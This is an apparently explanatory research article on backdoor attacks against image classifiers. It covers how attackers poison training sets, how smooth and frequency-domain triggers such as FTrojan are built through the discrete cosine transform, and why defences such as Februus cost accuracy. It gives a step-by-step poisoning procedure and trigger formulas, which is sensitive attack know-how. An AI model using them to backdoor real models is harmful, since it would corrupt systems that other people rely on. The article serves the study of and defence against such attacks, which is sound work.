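# Frequency-domain backdoor triggers in image classifiers, and why removing them can cost accuracy

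## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does frequency mean in an image?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a machine-learning model during training. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary images about as well as any other, but it gives images containing a certain pattern (the trigger) a label the attacker chose beforehand (the target label). The first triggers were easy to see, such as the small white square used in BadNets, the 2017 attack that started this line of research. Attackers have since looked for triggers that people overlook, and many now work with the frequency content of images, meaning how much of a picture consists of gradual change and how much of fine detail. Smooth triggers have little fine detail. Attackers make frequency-written triggers by changing the strength of chosen frequencies, coarse or fine. This work began with image classifiers and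 is still spreading to other models. *FreqDoor* (2026), for example, applies a frequency trigger to vision-language models, which produce text about images.

Defending against these triggers can ruin a classifier's accuracy without removing the backdoor. In *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues built a frequency-domain trigger called FTrojan and used it to backdoor a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then applied Februus, a defence that cuts out the image region most responsible for a prediction and fills the hole with a generative network. Before the defence, the model labelled 86.42% of clean images correctly and assigned the target label to 99.55% of triggered images. Afterwards, it still assigned that label to 76.73% of triggered images, and it labelled only 10.60% of clean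 images correctly, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 defences against 12 attacks and found that most of the defences could weaken the backdoor without a large fall in accuracy on clean images. But *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of defences against its own faint trigger and found none that consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of usefulness. The presence of a backdoor alone therefore cannot explain the loss, which may come from the kind of trigger or from the defence. Februus, for example, works by finding a suspicious region, but FTrojan's trigger covers the whole image.

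### How an attacker poisons a training set

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 5,000 in each class. Suppose an attacker wants to make a model classify any image as a ship, and can alter 5% of the training images, a share called the poisoning rate.

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, and chooses "ship" as the target label.
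2. The attacker picks 2,500 training images at random from the nine other classes and adds the trigger to each.
3. The attacker changes the labels of those 2,500 images to "ship" and puts them back among the other 47,500.
4. The victim, who knows nothing of this, trains a classifier on all 50,000 images in the ordinary way.
5. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to a photograph of a dog, and the model answers "ship". For the same photograph without the trigger it answers "dog".

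Nothing in the fourth step is unusual. Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025), in *3S-Attack*, write ordinary training as a search for the weights θ that make the average penalty smallest:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is a training image, y_i its label, f_θ the model, N the number of images, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer. Without changing the formula, the attacker replaces some of the pairs (x_i, y_i) with (T(x_i), y_t), where T adds the trigger and y_t is the target label.

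In the example, 7,500 images now carry the label "ship", and a third of those are dogs, trucks, frogs and so on that share nothing except the trigger. Every image with the trigger is labelled "ship". Training minimises the penalty, so it favours a model that ties the trigger to "ship". Doing so lowers the penalty on 2,500 images and raises it very little on the other 47,500, because none of them carry the trigger. A model can therefore contain a backdoor and otherwise work well. With this poisoning rate and target label, Wang and colleagues got FTrojan to succeed on 99.97% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, while accuracy on clean images fell from 87.12% to 86.05%.

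Changing labels can expose the attack, though, because anyone who looks through the training set may notice a dog labelled "ship", however faint the trigger is. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and keeping their labels. But this gives the model less reason to learn the trigger, since a poisoned ship still looks like a ship and the model can learn to classify it from the hull and water alone. Many clean-label attacks compensate by optimising the trigger at length, often against a stand-in model. Yang and colleagues showed that neither heavy computation nor many images are necessary. Using a trigger that changed brightness by at most 10 levels out of 255, they altered 20 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and reached an attack success rate of up to 95.72%.

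In the usual setting, the attacker has access only to part of the training data, not to the model's architecture, weights or training procedure. According to Yin and colleagues, the attacker can post poisoned images online and wait for someone to collect them, or can be the outside firm that collects or labels the victim's data. Posting images online suits clean-label poisoning particularly well, because whoever collects the images may relabel them. Wu and colleagues distinguish all these attacks from those in which the attacker also controls training, and so can fit the trigger and the weights to each other. Some researchers assume the attacker knows more. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) compute a smooth trigger using an already trained classifier, and assume the attacker knows the training set and the likely target model.

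### Why a defence needs two numbers

Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target label. Both the attacker and the defender want high clean accuracy, but the attacker wants a high attack success rate and the defender wants a low one.

Either number alone is easy to satisfy. A defender who does nothing keeps clean accuracy exactly where it was. A defender who replaces the model with a random guess among ten classes cuts the attack success rate to about 10%, and takes clean accuracy down to 10% as well. Wu and colleagues therefore use a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate:

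$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ACC}}) + 1}{2}$$

Δ_ASR is the fall in attack success rate after the defence, and Δ_ACC is the fall in clean accuracy, both expressed as fractions. A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to zero without lowering clean accuracy scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. The last column below gives the formula's results for Wang and colleagues' Februus measurements. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

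| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.42% → 10.60% | 99.55% → 76.73% | 0.235 |
| GTSRB | 97.56% → 22.15% | 88.62% → 72.82% | 0.202 |

Both scores are far below 0.5, the score for doing nothing, so by this measure the user would have done better to leave the backdoored model alone. However, the score treats a point of attack success and a point of clean accuracy as equal in value, so even a useless classifier can score above 0.5. The random guesser from the previous paragraph would earn about 0.566 on the same CIFAR-10 model. A combined score is useful for ranking many defences, but it should be reported alongside attack success and clean accuracy.

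Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly. Unlike attack success rate, this measure still counts a failure if a defence stops the model from calling the triggered dog a ship but the model calls it a frog instead.

### The discrete cosine transform

To call a trigger smooth, or to place it at a certain frequency, one needs a way of taking an image apart by fineness. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) does this. It rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns made of cosine waves, from a completely flat field up to patterns that flip between light and dark at every pixel. JPEG compression relies on the same transform. For a grey image of M by N pixels, Stathaki, in *The 2D Discrete Cosine Transform*, gives a definition that one can build from two cosine waves, one running down the image and one running across it:

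$$p_u(x) = a(u)\cos\frac{\pi u(2x+1)}{2M}, \qquad q_v(y) = a(v)\cos\frac{\pi v(2y+1)}{2N}$$

The constant a(u) is √(1/M) for u = 0 and √(2/M) for every other u, and a(v) is the same with N in place of M. To get a coefficient, one multiplies each pixel by the values of both waves at that point and adds up the results:

$$C(u,v) = \sum_{x=0}^{M-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} p_u(x)\,q_v(y)\,f(x,y)$$

In this formula, f(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in row x and column y, counting from zero. The product of the two cosines is a pattern that makes u half-waves from top to bottom and v half-waves from left to right. The double sum measures how strongly the image matches that pattern, and the result, C(u, v), is the pattern's weight, or coefficient. When u and v are both zero, the cosines equal 1 everywhere, so C(0, 0) is the average brightness times a constant. A frequency band is a group of coefficients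 whose patterns are similarly fine. In a colour image, each colour channel is transformed separately.

The constants a(u) and a(v) make the transform orthonormal, so the same patterns and constants turn the coefficients back into the image. Orthonormality also makes the sum of the squared coefficients equal to the sum of the squared pixel values. This sum is the image's energy, and because the transform preserves it, we can calculate what share lies in each frequency band.

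An image of two by two pixels is small enough to do by hand:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 100 & 98 \\ 96 & 94 \end{pmatrix}$$

With M = N = 2, the constants are a(0) = 1/√2 and a(1) = 1. For index 1 the cosine is 1/√2 at the first pixel and −1/√2 at the second. Every product of constants and cosines is then +1/2 or −1/2, and the four coefficients are plain sums and differences:

- C(0,0) = (100 + 98 + 96 + 94)/2 = 194
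- C(0,1) = (100 − 98 + 96 − 94)/2 = 2
- C(1,0) = (100 + 98 − 96 − 94)/2 = 4
- C(1,1) = (100 − 98 − 96 + 94)/2 = 0

The energy is 37,656 whether summed over the pixels or the coefficients, and C(0,0) accounts for 37,636 of it. The image is almost all average brightness, with a slight fade towards the bottom and right.

Now raise C(1,1) from 0 to 4 and transform back. The pattern that belongs to C(1,1) is +1/2, −1/2 in the top row and −1/2, +1/2 in the bottom row, so the pixels move by +2, −2, −2 and +2:

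$$\begin{pmatrix} 102 & 96 \\ 94 & 96 \end{pmatrix}$$

A frequency-domain trigger changes an image's frequency coefficients, and changing even one coefficient slightly changes every pixel. The same change to a coefficient alters pixels less on average in a larger image, because the added energy is spread over more of them. In a 32 by 32 image, changing one coefficient by 32 changes the 1,024 pixels by a root mean square of one brightness level.

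The MathWorks documentation for MATLAB gives the calculation in matrix form as TATᵀ, where A is the image and the rows of T hold the one-dimensional cosine patterns. The size of a coefficient depends on scaling constants, which vary between sources. SciPy, a scientific library, puts a factor of 2 in front of the sum and does not normalise by default. Zeng and colleagues print constants half as large as the orthonormal ones, which makes each two-dimensional coefficient a quarter of the size. The patterns are the same in all these versions, but a statement such as "the trigger changes a coefficient by 30" can be interpreted only if the constants are known.

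### Where natural images keep their energy

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to resemble each other. Skies, walls and skin change gradually, and sharp edges take up little of the picture. Low-frequency coefficients are therefore large and high-frequency ones small, and the decline follows a fairly regular curve:

$$P(f) \propto \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 2$$

P(f) is the power, or average squared strength, of the patterns at spatial frequency f, which can be measured in cycles per image. With α = 2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) credit the observation that power falls as frequency rises to 1987 papers by Field and by Burton and Moorhead, and show the same decline in CIFAR-10. Researchers usually measure this decline with the Fourier transform, which is closely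 related to the DCT and also separates an image into patterns from coarse to fine.

The exponent of 2 is a rule of thumb. Koch, Denzler and Redies (2010), in *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art*, measured 2.03 for photographs of natural scenes, 2.75 for objects and 3.54 for faces. *The Shape of Events* (2026) gives 2.46 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, over a middle range of frequencies. Mao and Li (2026), in *Flicker-DDPM*, found 2.70 across all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Some authors plot amplitude, the square root of power, which halves the exponent, so the typical amplitude slopes of 0.8 to 1.6 in *Nature in motion* correspond to power exponents of 1.6 to 3.2.

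The finest wave that a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image can hold along one axis has 16 cycles. With an exponent of 2.70, power at that frequency is about 1/1,800 of the power at one cycle. There are more fine patterns than coarse ones, which makes up for part of the difference. But if the power law held exactly over that range, the frequencies below 4 cycles would still contain about 70% of the variation, with only about a sixteenth of the coefficients.

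The DCT is linear, so when an attacker adds a trigger pattern to an image, the pattern's coefficients are added to the image's. A faint low-frequency pattern changes coefficients that are already large and vary widely between photographs, while an equally faint high-frequency pattern changes coefficients that are very small in a clean photograph.

### Smooth, frequency-written and invisible are different things

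Papers on these attacks often conflate three properties of a trigger: having little high-frequency content, being made by editing frequency coefficients, and being invisible both to a person looking at the picture and to an analyst looking at its spectrum. A trigger can have any one of these without the others.

Smoothness describes the finished pattern, however the attacker made it. Zeng and colleagues made their smooth trigger without editing any coefficients, using calculations on pixels and a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual changes and weakens fine detail. Wang and colleagues did edit coefficients to make the FTrojan trigger, but they chose one at a middle frequency and one at a high frequency, so the result is not smooth. An attacker who edited only low-frequency coefficients would get a smooth trigger. The Checkerboard trigger is not smooth, and it was made without editing coefficients.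 It is a pixel pattern that alternates between lighter and darker at every step, like the C(1,1) pattern of the worked example repeated across the whole image, and its energy lies at the highest frequencies. Yang and colleagues derived it from the statistics of natural images by looking for the faint fixed pattern that stands out most against the ordinary variation among photographs.

A trigger that is hard to see can still be conspicuous in the frequency spectrum. The designers of one older trigger that Zeng and colleagues examined had limited the overall size of the pixel changes so that people would miss them, but its DCT still showed strong high-frequency content. Conversely, a slow wave across a picture can be visible while leaving the high frequencies nearly untouched. Wang and colleagues count the background wave left by SIG, an attack that adds a fixed sine wave, among the traces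 people can generally detect.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the most common measure of visibility, expresses in decibels how little an image has changed, with higher values for smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report 40.9 decibels for FTrojan and 25.2 for SIG. But PSNR depends only on the total energy of the change. In the two-by-two example, adding 4 to C(0,1) gives the same PSNR as adding 4 to C(1,1), although the first change is a gentle slope and the second is the finest pattern the image can hold. A trigger can therefore have a high PSNR and still be easy to see in the spectrum.

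Some attackers try to hide the trigger in both the visible image and its frequencies. Yin and colleagues' attack, DUBA, embeds its trigger through a wavelet transform, which also separates coarse structure from fine detail, and then smooths it with Fourier and cosine transforms. Defenders can also look inside the model, where a trigger that is hard to see may still produce distinctive activity, according to *FreqDoor*. Yin and colleagues designed their trigger to be inconspicuous there too, by building it from features the model already associates with clean images.

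## How does a smooth trigger avoid the traces that ordinary triggers leave?

Smooth triggers came out of a study of ordinary ones. In 2021 Zeng and colleagues examined the frequency content of eight published triggers, which earlier work on backdoors had neglected. The eight included the white square from BadNets, a watermark, Hello Kitty blended faintly over the whole image, a fake facial feature made by an image generator, and two patterns optimised to escape notice. They averaged the DCT spectra of clean images and of images carrying each trigger, using 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from PubFig, a collection of celebrity face photographs. Not every trigger suited both collections, but each one they tried added strong high-frequency content. A detector can learn to recognise this excess, which also appeared on GTSRB and on a collection of Chinese traffic signs.

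The 2021 finding covered eight triggers but not SIG, a sine-wave attack that Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024) describe in *LADDER* as causing only slight variations in the background. A slow sine wave has very little fine detail, so at least one fairly smooth trigger already existed. The finding concerns the common kinds of trigger, and the fine detail has a different origin in each.

### Adding a trigger adds its spectrum

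Suppose an attacker adds a trigger t to an image f, pixel by pixel. Using the waves p and q from the definition of the DCT, the coefficients of the result are

$$C_{f+t}(u,v)=\sum_{x,y}p_u(x)\,q_v(y)\,\big[f(x,y)+t(x,y)\big]=C_f(u,v)+C_t(u,v)$$

The DCT is linear because it uses the same waves for every image, so the DCT of a photograph with a trigger added is the DCT of the photograph plus the DCT of the trigger.

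Energy is the square of the sum, C_f² + 2C_fC_t + C_t². In a single photograph the middle term may be negative, and the trigger may cancel some of the fine detail. But a given fine pattern has a positive weight in some photographs and a negative one in others. If the positive and negative weights balance, the middle term averages to zero over many images, and the average energy rises by C_t², the trigger's own energy at that frequency. An average over thousands of images can therefore reveal a trigger that is hard to find in any one of them.

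Some triggers replace pixels instead of adding to them. Zeng and colleagues write the resulting image as T + mask × orig, where orig is the original photograph, T is the trigger on a black background, and the mask is zero under the trigger and one elsewhere. This is equivalent to adding the trigger minus the pixels it covers. The added pattern differs between photographs, but it always stops abruptly at the border of the patch.

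### Where the fine detail comes from

A row of four pixels shows why abrupt borders matter. The DCT splits the row into its average and three increasingly fine patterns. If the brightness climbs steadily (9, 11, 13, 15), the finest pattern accounts for about 0.5% of the variation around the average, compared with about 15% if it climbs in one step (10, 10, 14, 14). Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, explain the spectrum of natural images in the same way: a few low-frequency waves can approximate an area of similar colour, but an edge needs high-frequency ones.

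A small patch such as the BadNets square has sharp edges, which put some of its energy into high frequencies. In the extreme case of a single brightened pixel, the energy is divided equally among all the frequency coefficients, when averaged over the positions the pixel could occupy, whereas a photograph's energy is concentrated in the low-frequency ones. Larger patches have a greater share of their energy in low frequencies, but a uniform four-by-four square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image still puts about 8% into patterns that make 16 or more half-waves in at least one direction. Attackers usually make such squares much brighter or darker than their surroundings, so that 8% can be a large amount of energy.

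Blending covers the whole image and has no border, so its traces need another explanation. Zeng and colleagues attribute them to the mixing of two unrelated pictures, which can increase the differences between neighbouring pixels. An outline from the cartoon may cross a stretch of sky where the photograph had no edge at all. This is right as far as it goes, but linearity adds a condition. Let the blended image be (1 − a) times the photograph plus a times the second picture, and let D_f and D_k be the average squared differences between neighbouring pixels in the photograph and the second picture. If the two are unrelated, the blend has

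$$D_{\text{blend}}=(1-a)^2D_f+a^2D_k$$

With a = 0.2 this is 0.64 D_f + 0.04 D_k, which exceeds D_f only if D_k is more than nine times as large. Blending two ordinary photographs in these proportions would make neighbouring pixels more alike on average. The extra fine detail must therefore come from a second picture with much harder edges, as a cartoon may well have, or from an attacker who adds the second picture without dimming the first. The attacker does the latter with the watermark trigger, stamping it directly onto the photograph so that its edges add to the photograph's own. One of the two optimised patterns is itself high-frequency noise, which accounts for its extra fine detail.

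Image generators leave traces for a third reason. The trigger here came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator enlarges a short list of numbers in stages until it has a full picture, and each stage adds new pixels that must be filled in. The crudest method copies the nearest pixel. Doubling the row (10, 14) this way produces (10, 10, 14, 14), which has the same abrupt step as the earlier example.

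Frank and colleagues tested this explanation by training the generator StyleGAN three times on photographs of bedrooms, changing only the enlargement method. Methods that smoothed the new pixels more left weaker traces. They also found grid-like patterns in the spectra of four different GANs trained on photographs of dogs. Zeng and colleagues used the same explanation for their GAN-made trigger. They examined that trigger only on the face photographs because CIFAR-10 images are too small to generate an effective one. The cause of the traces can be derived mathematically for patches and blends, but for GANs the evidence comes from Frank and colleagues' experiments with generators of that period.

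### A search with a training run inside it

Zeng and colleagues tried to make a smooth trigger by blurring an existing one, but the resulting backdoor worked badly. They therefore set up an optimisation problem to find the smooth pattern that a network would most reliably connect with the target label after training on it.

The problem needs a measure of roughness, which they took from Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*. That work concerns adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that make an ordinary, unpoisoned classifier give a wrong answer. To measure how rough a pattern δ is, one blurs it with a low-pass filter g, subtracts the blurred version from the original, and adds up the squares of what remains:

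$$\Omega(\delta;g)=\lVert \delta-\delta*g\rVert_2^2$$

The star stands for applying the filter. A simple filter, for example, replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. It blurs a row that alternates between +1 and −1 to zero, so all of the row's energy counts as roughness. It leaves a steady slope unchanged except at the ends, so the slope counts as almost perfectly smooth.

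With this measure, the search for a smooth trigger becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f_{\theta_p}(x_i+\delta),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(\delta;g)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta_p=\arg\min_\theta\Big[\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_j \ell\big(f_\theta(x_j+\delta),y_t\big)\Big]$$

and every pixel of x_i + δ must stay within the allowed range, here from 0 to 1. The second line is the inner level, the victim's ordinary training on clean images x_i and poisoned images x_j + δ, which produces the weights θ_p. The first line is the outer level, where the attacker looks for a trigger δ that the trained network maps to the target label and that is also smooth. The number λ sets how heavily roughness counts against a candidate.

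The best trigger depends on the network, which in turn depends on the trigger it was trained on. To evaluate a candidate trigger exactly, the attacker would have to train a network from scratch, then train another after each small change to the trigger. Even this would not guarantee the best solution, because training a neural network is a non-convex problem, meaning that a search can settle on a solution that is only better than those close to it.

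In *SmoothFool*, Dabouei and colleagues minimised the size of the perturbation plus its roughness. The backdoor version replaces the size term with a penalty for missing the target label, so a smooth pattern can grow without penalty as long as the pixels stay within range.

### The shortcut through a trained classifier

Zeng and colleagues avoided solving the two-level problem by replacing the network that would result from poisoning with a fixed classifier already trained on clean data. Their search starts with a blank trigger and a randomly chosen target class, then goes through the images one by one. Wherever the current trigger fails to produce the target class, the search uses the gradient to find the small change to each pixel that would most increase the classifier's score for that class. The low-pass filter removes the fine detail from this change, and the search adds the rest to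 the trigger. Over repeated passes, the trigger accumulates smooth changes that work on many images. The search ends when the trigger misleads the classifier on a preset share of the images.

The filter has to act on every update because gradients are full of fine detail. When Zeng and colleagues merely searched until the trigger met a limit on roughness, isolated spikes kept pushing it over the limit. But filtering has a price, which the geometry in *SmoothFool* makes clear. Close to an image, treat the boundary between two classes as flat, and let w be the direction that crosses it fastest. The shortest change that reaches the boundary has some length d. If the attacker has to move along a blurred direction instead, at an angle φ to w, the necessary length is

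$$\frac{d}{\cos\varphi}$$

At 80 degrees this is nearly six times d. Dabouei and colleagues observed that the fine structure of the gradient makes the angle large in practice, so smooth perturbations often push pixels outside the allowed range. A backdoor attacker has an advantage here because training on the trigger moves the victim network's boundaries to fit it. Still, the calculation is a reason to expect smooth patterns to be larger than rough ones with the same effect on a given classifier.

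Pixels that leave the allowed range need correcting. The usual method, clipping, cuts each offending pixel back to the limit and leaves its neighbours alone, which creates new edges in a smooth pattern. Zeng and colleagues rescaled the whole image instead:

$$M(z)=\frac{z-\min z}{\max z-\min z}$$

Here z is the image with the trigger added. Subtracting a constant changes only C(0,0), and dividing by a constant scales all the coefficients equally, so the balance between coarse and fine patterns stays the same. The drawback is that the contrast of the entire picture changes, including in areas where the trigger itself is weak.

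The search also sets the target class, which is unusual. After each pass, it adds the trigger to a sample of images and makes the most common wrong answer the new target. Earlier work had shown that universal perturbations (single patterns that mislead a classifier on most images) tend to push images into a few dominant classes, and the search exploits that tendency. This makes the attack stronger, but the attacker can't freely choose the target.

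Because the search never trains a poisoned network, it finds a smooth pattern that already misleads a clean one. Poisoning then strengthens this existing weakness. Measuring how much of the attack's success comes from poisoning would require adding the same trigger to images given to a model trained without poison and counting how often that model predicts the target label. The published results lack this baseline. It would also help in judging defences, since a repair that erased everything the model learned from the poisoned images might still leave the original weakness in place.

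### What the optimised trigger achieved

For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues computed the trigger from a small convolutional network that classified 85.50% of clean images correctly. They then added the trigger to 10% of the training images and trained a model on the poisoned set. For comparison, they repeated the poisoning with five patterns made by passing random patches and nature images through the low-pass filter. They also ran the optimised attack on GTSRB at the same poisoning rate.

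| Trigger | Clean accuracy, normal training → poisoned training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised smooth trigger, CIFAR-10 | 85.50% → 84.54% | 97.25% |
| Blurred patterns, CIFAR-10 (average of five) | 85.50% → 76.29% | 75.54% |
| Optimised smooth trigger, GTSRB | 97.45% → 97.42% | 97.86% |

The optimised trigger lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on GTSRB. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), attack success on CIFAR-10 was already around 95%, while the model's training accuracy was still below 30%. On GTSRB, attack success passed 90% within one epoch.

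The blurred patterns did worse on both measures, and models took longer to learn them. A likely reason is that a blurred patch resembles ordinary shading in photographs, such as a soft shadow or an unevenly lit wall. A network that confuses the two may miss the trigger, so the attack fails, or may give a clean image the target label, which lowers clean accuracy. The optimised pattern is equally smooth, but it is made from changes to which a trained classifier already responds strongly, so a new network can distinguish it from shading more easily. Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

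In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022), which describes a different attack, lower-frequency triggers were similarly harder for networks to learn. They therefore needed a slightly higher intensity, which could make them visible and reduce accuracy on clean data.

The comparison is limited because an average of five patterns doesn't show how much they differed, and a stronger blurred pattern might have done better. Even so, a gap of more than 20 points in attack success is large. The blurred triggers also lowered the model's clean accuracy by about nine points before any defence was applied. A poorly chosen trigger can therefore reduce accuracy by itself, and an evaluation that compares a repaired model with one that was never poisoned could wrongly attribute that loss to the repair.

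The original experiments also favoured the attacker, who had a trained copy of the likely target model. Later results suggest that the attack does not depend on the small network used in 2021. The smooth trigger has become a standard test case called LF, for low frequency, and *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) still includes it. In that paper, the undefended LF model classifies 61.40% of clean images correctly, against 61.77% for the BadNets model, so the task is harder than CIFAR-10, but the smooth trigger lowers accuracy only slightly more than BadNets does. The results table lists no attack success rate for the undefended LF model, but calculating it from the effectiveness rates of three different defences gives about 97.8% each time.

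### Is the smooth trigger visible in the picture?

Gao, Chen and colleagues, who introduced the DUBA attack in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2024), object that the smooth trigger is hidden in the spectrum but "apparent in the spatial domain", meaning in the image itself. If they are right, the attacker has exchanged one kind of trace for another. But they give no measurement to support this, and their comparison of image quality, which covers five attacks on four datasets, does not include the smooth trigger.

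The original evidence is also weak. Zeng and colleagues describe their trigger as satisfactorily hidden in both the image and the spectrum. They print the trigger, with its values multiplied by five, beside a triggered image. A pattern that needs such magnification is probably fairly faint, but they don't report PSNR or any other measure of the change, so readers have to judge from an image 32 pixels wide.

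Wu and colleagues come closest to an independent test. They compared triggered and clean images for a range of attacks, using several measures of quality, and found small differences in most cases. They name the smooth trigger as an exception because it may produce a large difference in Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images using features extracted by a neural network. Their explanation, which fits the formula, is that the optimisation confines the trigger to low frequencies but does not limit how far the triggered image may depart from the original.

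This only partly supports the objection. Wu and colleagues calculated FID between triggered images and clean images of the target class, rather than between each triggered image and its original, and a difference in network features may not be visible to a person. Their own catalogue of attacks lists the smooth trigger as invisible.

The attack success rate of 97.25% is also hard to compare with the results of other attacks without a figure for the trigger's visibility, because attackers can usually raise the success rate by using a stronger, more visible trigger. In *IU* (2026), which describes an attack with an adjustable minimum PSNR, attack success was high at 28 decibels and fell at 32 and 34, as the trigger became harder to see.

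A smooth trigger can also be visible without looking suspicious. According to Dabouei and colleagues, an attacker can pass smooth perturbations off as natural effects such as shadows, which allows the changes to be considerably larger. A person checking a training set may ignore a soft dark area, but would be much less likely to ignore a white square that appears in the same corner of thousands of photographs.

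Researchers disagree about whether low frequencies are a good place to hide a trigger. *WPDA* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves the lowest frequency band of each image unchanged because that band always affects how the picture looks, and illustrates the point with an image whose low frequencies have been removed. But removing a whole band changes an image far more than adding a faint pattern to that band, so the illustration does not show that every low-frequency trigger is visible. Liu and colleagues argue that the low frequencies hold so much of a picture's content that a trigger can be added there without visible damage, and that a trigger placed there is more likely to survive compression and filtering.

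*LADDER* gives this second view some experimental support. Its attack searches for low-frequency triggers, treating attack success and the size of the change as separate goals. Across five datasets, Liu and colleagues report attack success of at least 99%, with changes to the image between 1.12 and 196.74 times smaller than those of other stealthy attacks. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) describes a related search that limits only the difference between the clean and triggered spectra. This also limits the difference in pixels, because the DCT preserves energy and so the distance between two images is the same in coefficients as in pixels. These results indicate that low-frequency triggers can be small, so if the 2021 trigger is conspicuous, the more likely cause is that its size was not limited.

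## How are triggers written into chosen frequencies of an image?

Zeng and colleagues shaped their smooth trigger in pixels. Other attackers transform an image into frequency coefficients, change some of them, and transform the result back into pixels. Their attacks differ mainly in which coefficients they change and whether they add to a coefficient or replace it.

### Two coefficients and one fixed pattern

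FTrojan, the attack that Februus failed to remove, is the simplest of these. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021), a longer preprint of the FTrojan paper, describes how to build it in five steps.

1. The attacker converts the image from red, green and blue (RGB) into a brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, U and V. People notice small changes in colour less than small changes in brightness, so the attacker leaves Y alone.
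2. The attacker cuts U and V into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and applies the DCT to each block. A CIFAR-10 image is a single block, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49.
3. In every block of U and V, the attacker adds a fixed amount to C(15,15), a middle frequency, and to C(31,31), the finest pattern the block can hold. The amount is 30 for small images and 50 for the larger ones.
4. The inverse DCT turns the coefficients back into U and V values.
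5. The attacker converts the three channels back to RGB, the format that most classifiers take.

Wang and colleagues used both a middle frequency and the highest one as a compromise. A change at the highest frequency is harder to see, but a change at a middle frequency is more likely to survive a blur.

The procedure looks like something the attacker must repeat for every image, but the trigger comes out the same each time. The DCT and the colour conversions are all linear, so adding a fixed amount to a coefficient adds a fixed pattern to the pixels. With the orthonormal constants, a(15) and a(31) both equal 1/4, and the pattern added to U and to V in a small image is

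$$t(x,y)=\frac{30}{16}\left[\cos\frac{15\pi(2x+1)}{64}\cos\frac{15\pi(2y+1)}{64}+\cos\frac{31\pi(2x+1)}{64}\cos\frac{31\pi(2y+1)}{64}\right]$$

where x and y run from 0 to 31. The cosines lie between −1 and 1, so no value in U or V moves by more than 3.75 levels out of 255. Converting back to RGB multiplies the pattern by a different constant in each channel. An attacker can therefore compute the pattern once and add it to any picture, as Wang and colleagues point out. Only rounding, and pixels already at the limit of their range, cause small deviations.

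The preprint prints DCT constants that differ from the orthonormal ones, but the orthonormal constants fit the reported results for one variant. When the attacker writes the same two amounts directly into red, green and blue, they give a PSNR of 45.7 decibels, the same value Wang and colleagues report for that variant on CIFAR-10.

The formula also shows why the pattern isn't smooth. Its first term makes 15 half-waves across 32 pixels in each direction, so it changes sign about every two pixels. The cosines in the second term simplify:

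$$\cos\frac{31\pi(2x+1)}{64}=(-1)^x\sin\frac{\pi(2x+1)}{64}$$

The factor (−1)^x flips the sign from one pixel to the next, and the sine makes the pattern fade towards the edges of the block. The second term is therefore a checkerboard, closely related to Yang and colleagues' Checkerboard trigger. With the usual colour conversion, FTrojan tints pixels very slightly towards purple or green, in a grid that covers the whole picture.

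Because the trigger leaves Y unchanged, converting a triggered image to greyscale with the same brightness weights would remove the trigger almost entirely. MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits, has no colour channels, so Wang and colleagues wrote the trigger into the single brightness channel.

### How well FTrojan works

Wang and colleagues tested FTrojan on five datasets at a poisoning rate of 5%. The default version described above averaged a 99.67% attack success rate and a loss of 0.71 percentage points in clean accuracy. They report 98.78% and 0.56 points for this version, but those figures are averages over all 23 results in their table, which also covers versions with only one coefficient or with other channels.

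| Dataset | Clean accuracy, normal training → poisoned training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40% → 99.36% | 99.94% |
| GTSRB | 97.20% → 96.63% | 99.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.12% → 86.05% | 99.97% |
| ImageNet, 16 classes | 79.60% → 78.63% | 99.38% |
| PubFig, 60 people | 89.50% → 88.62% | 99.83% |

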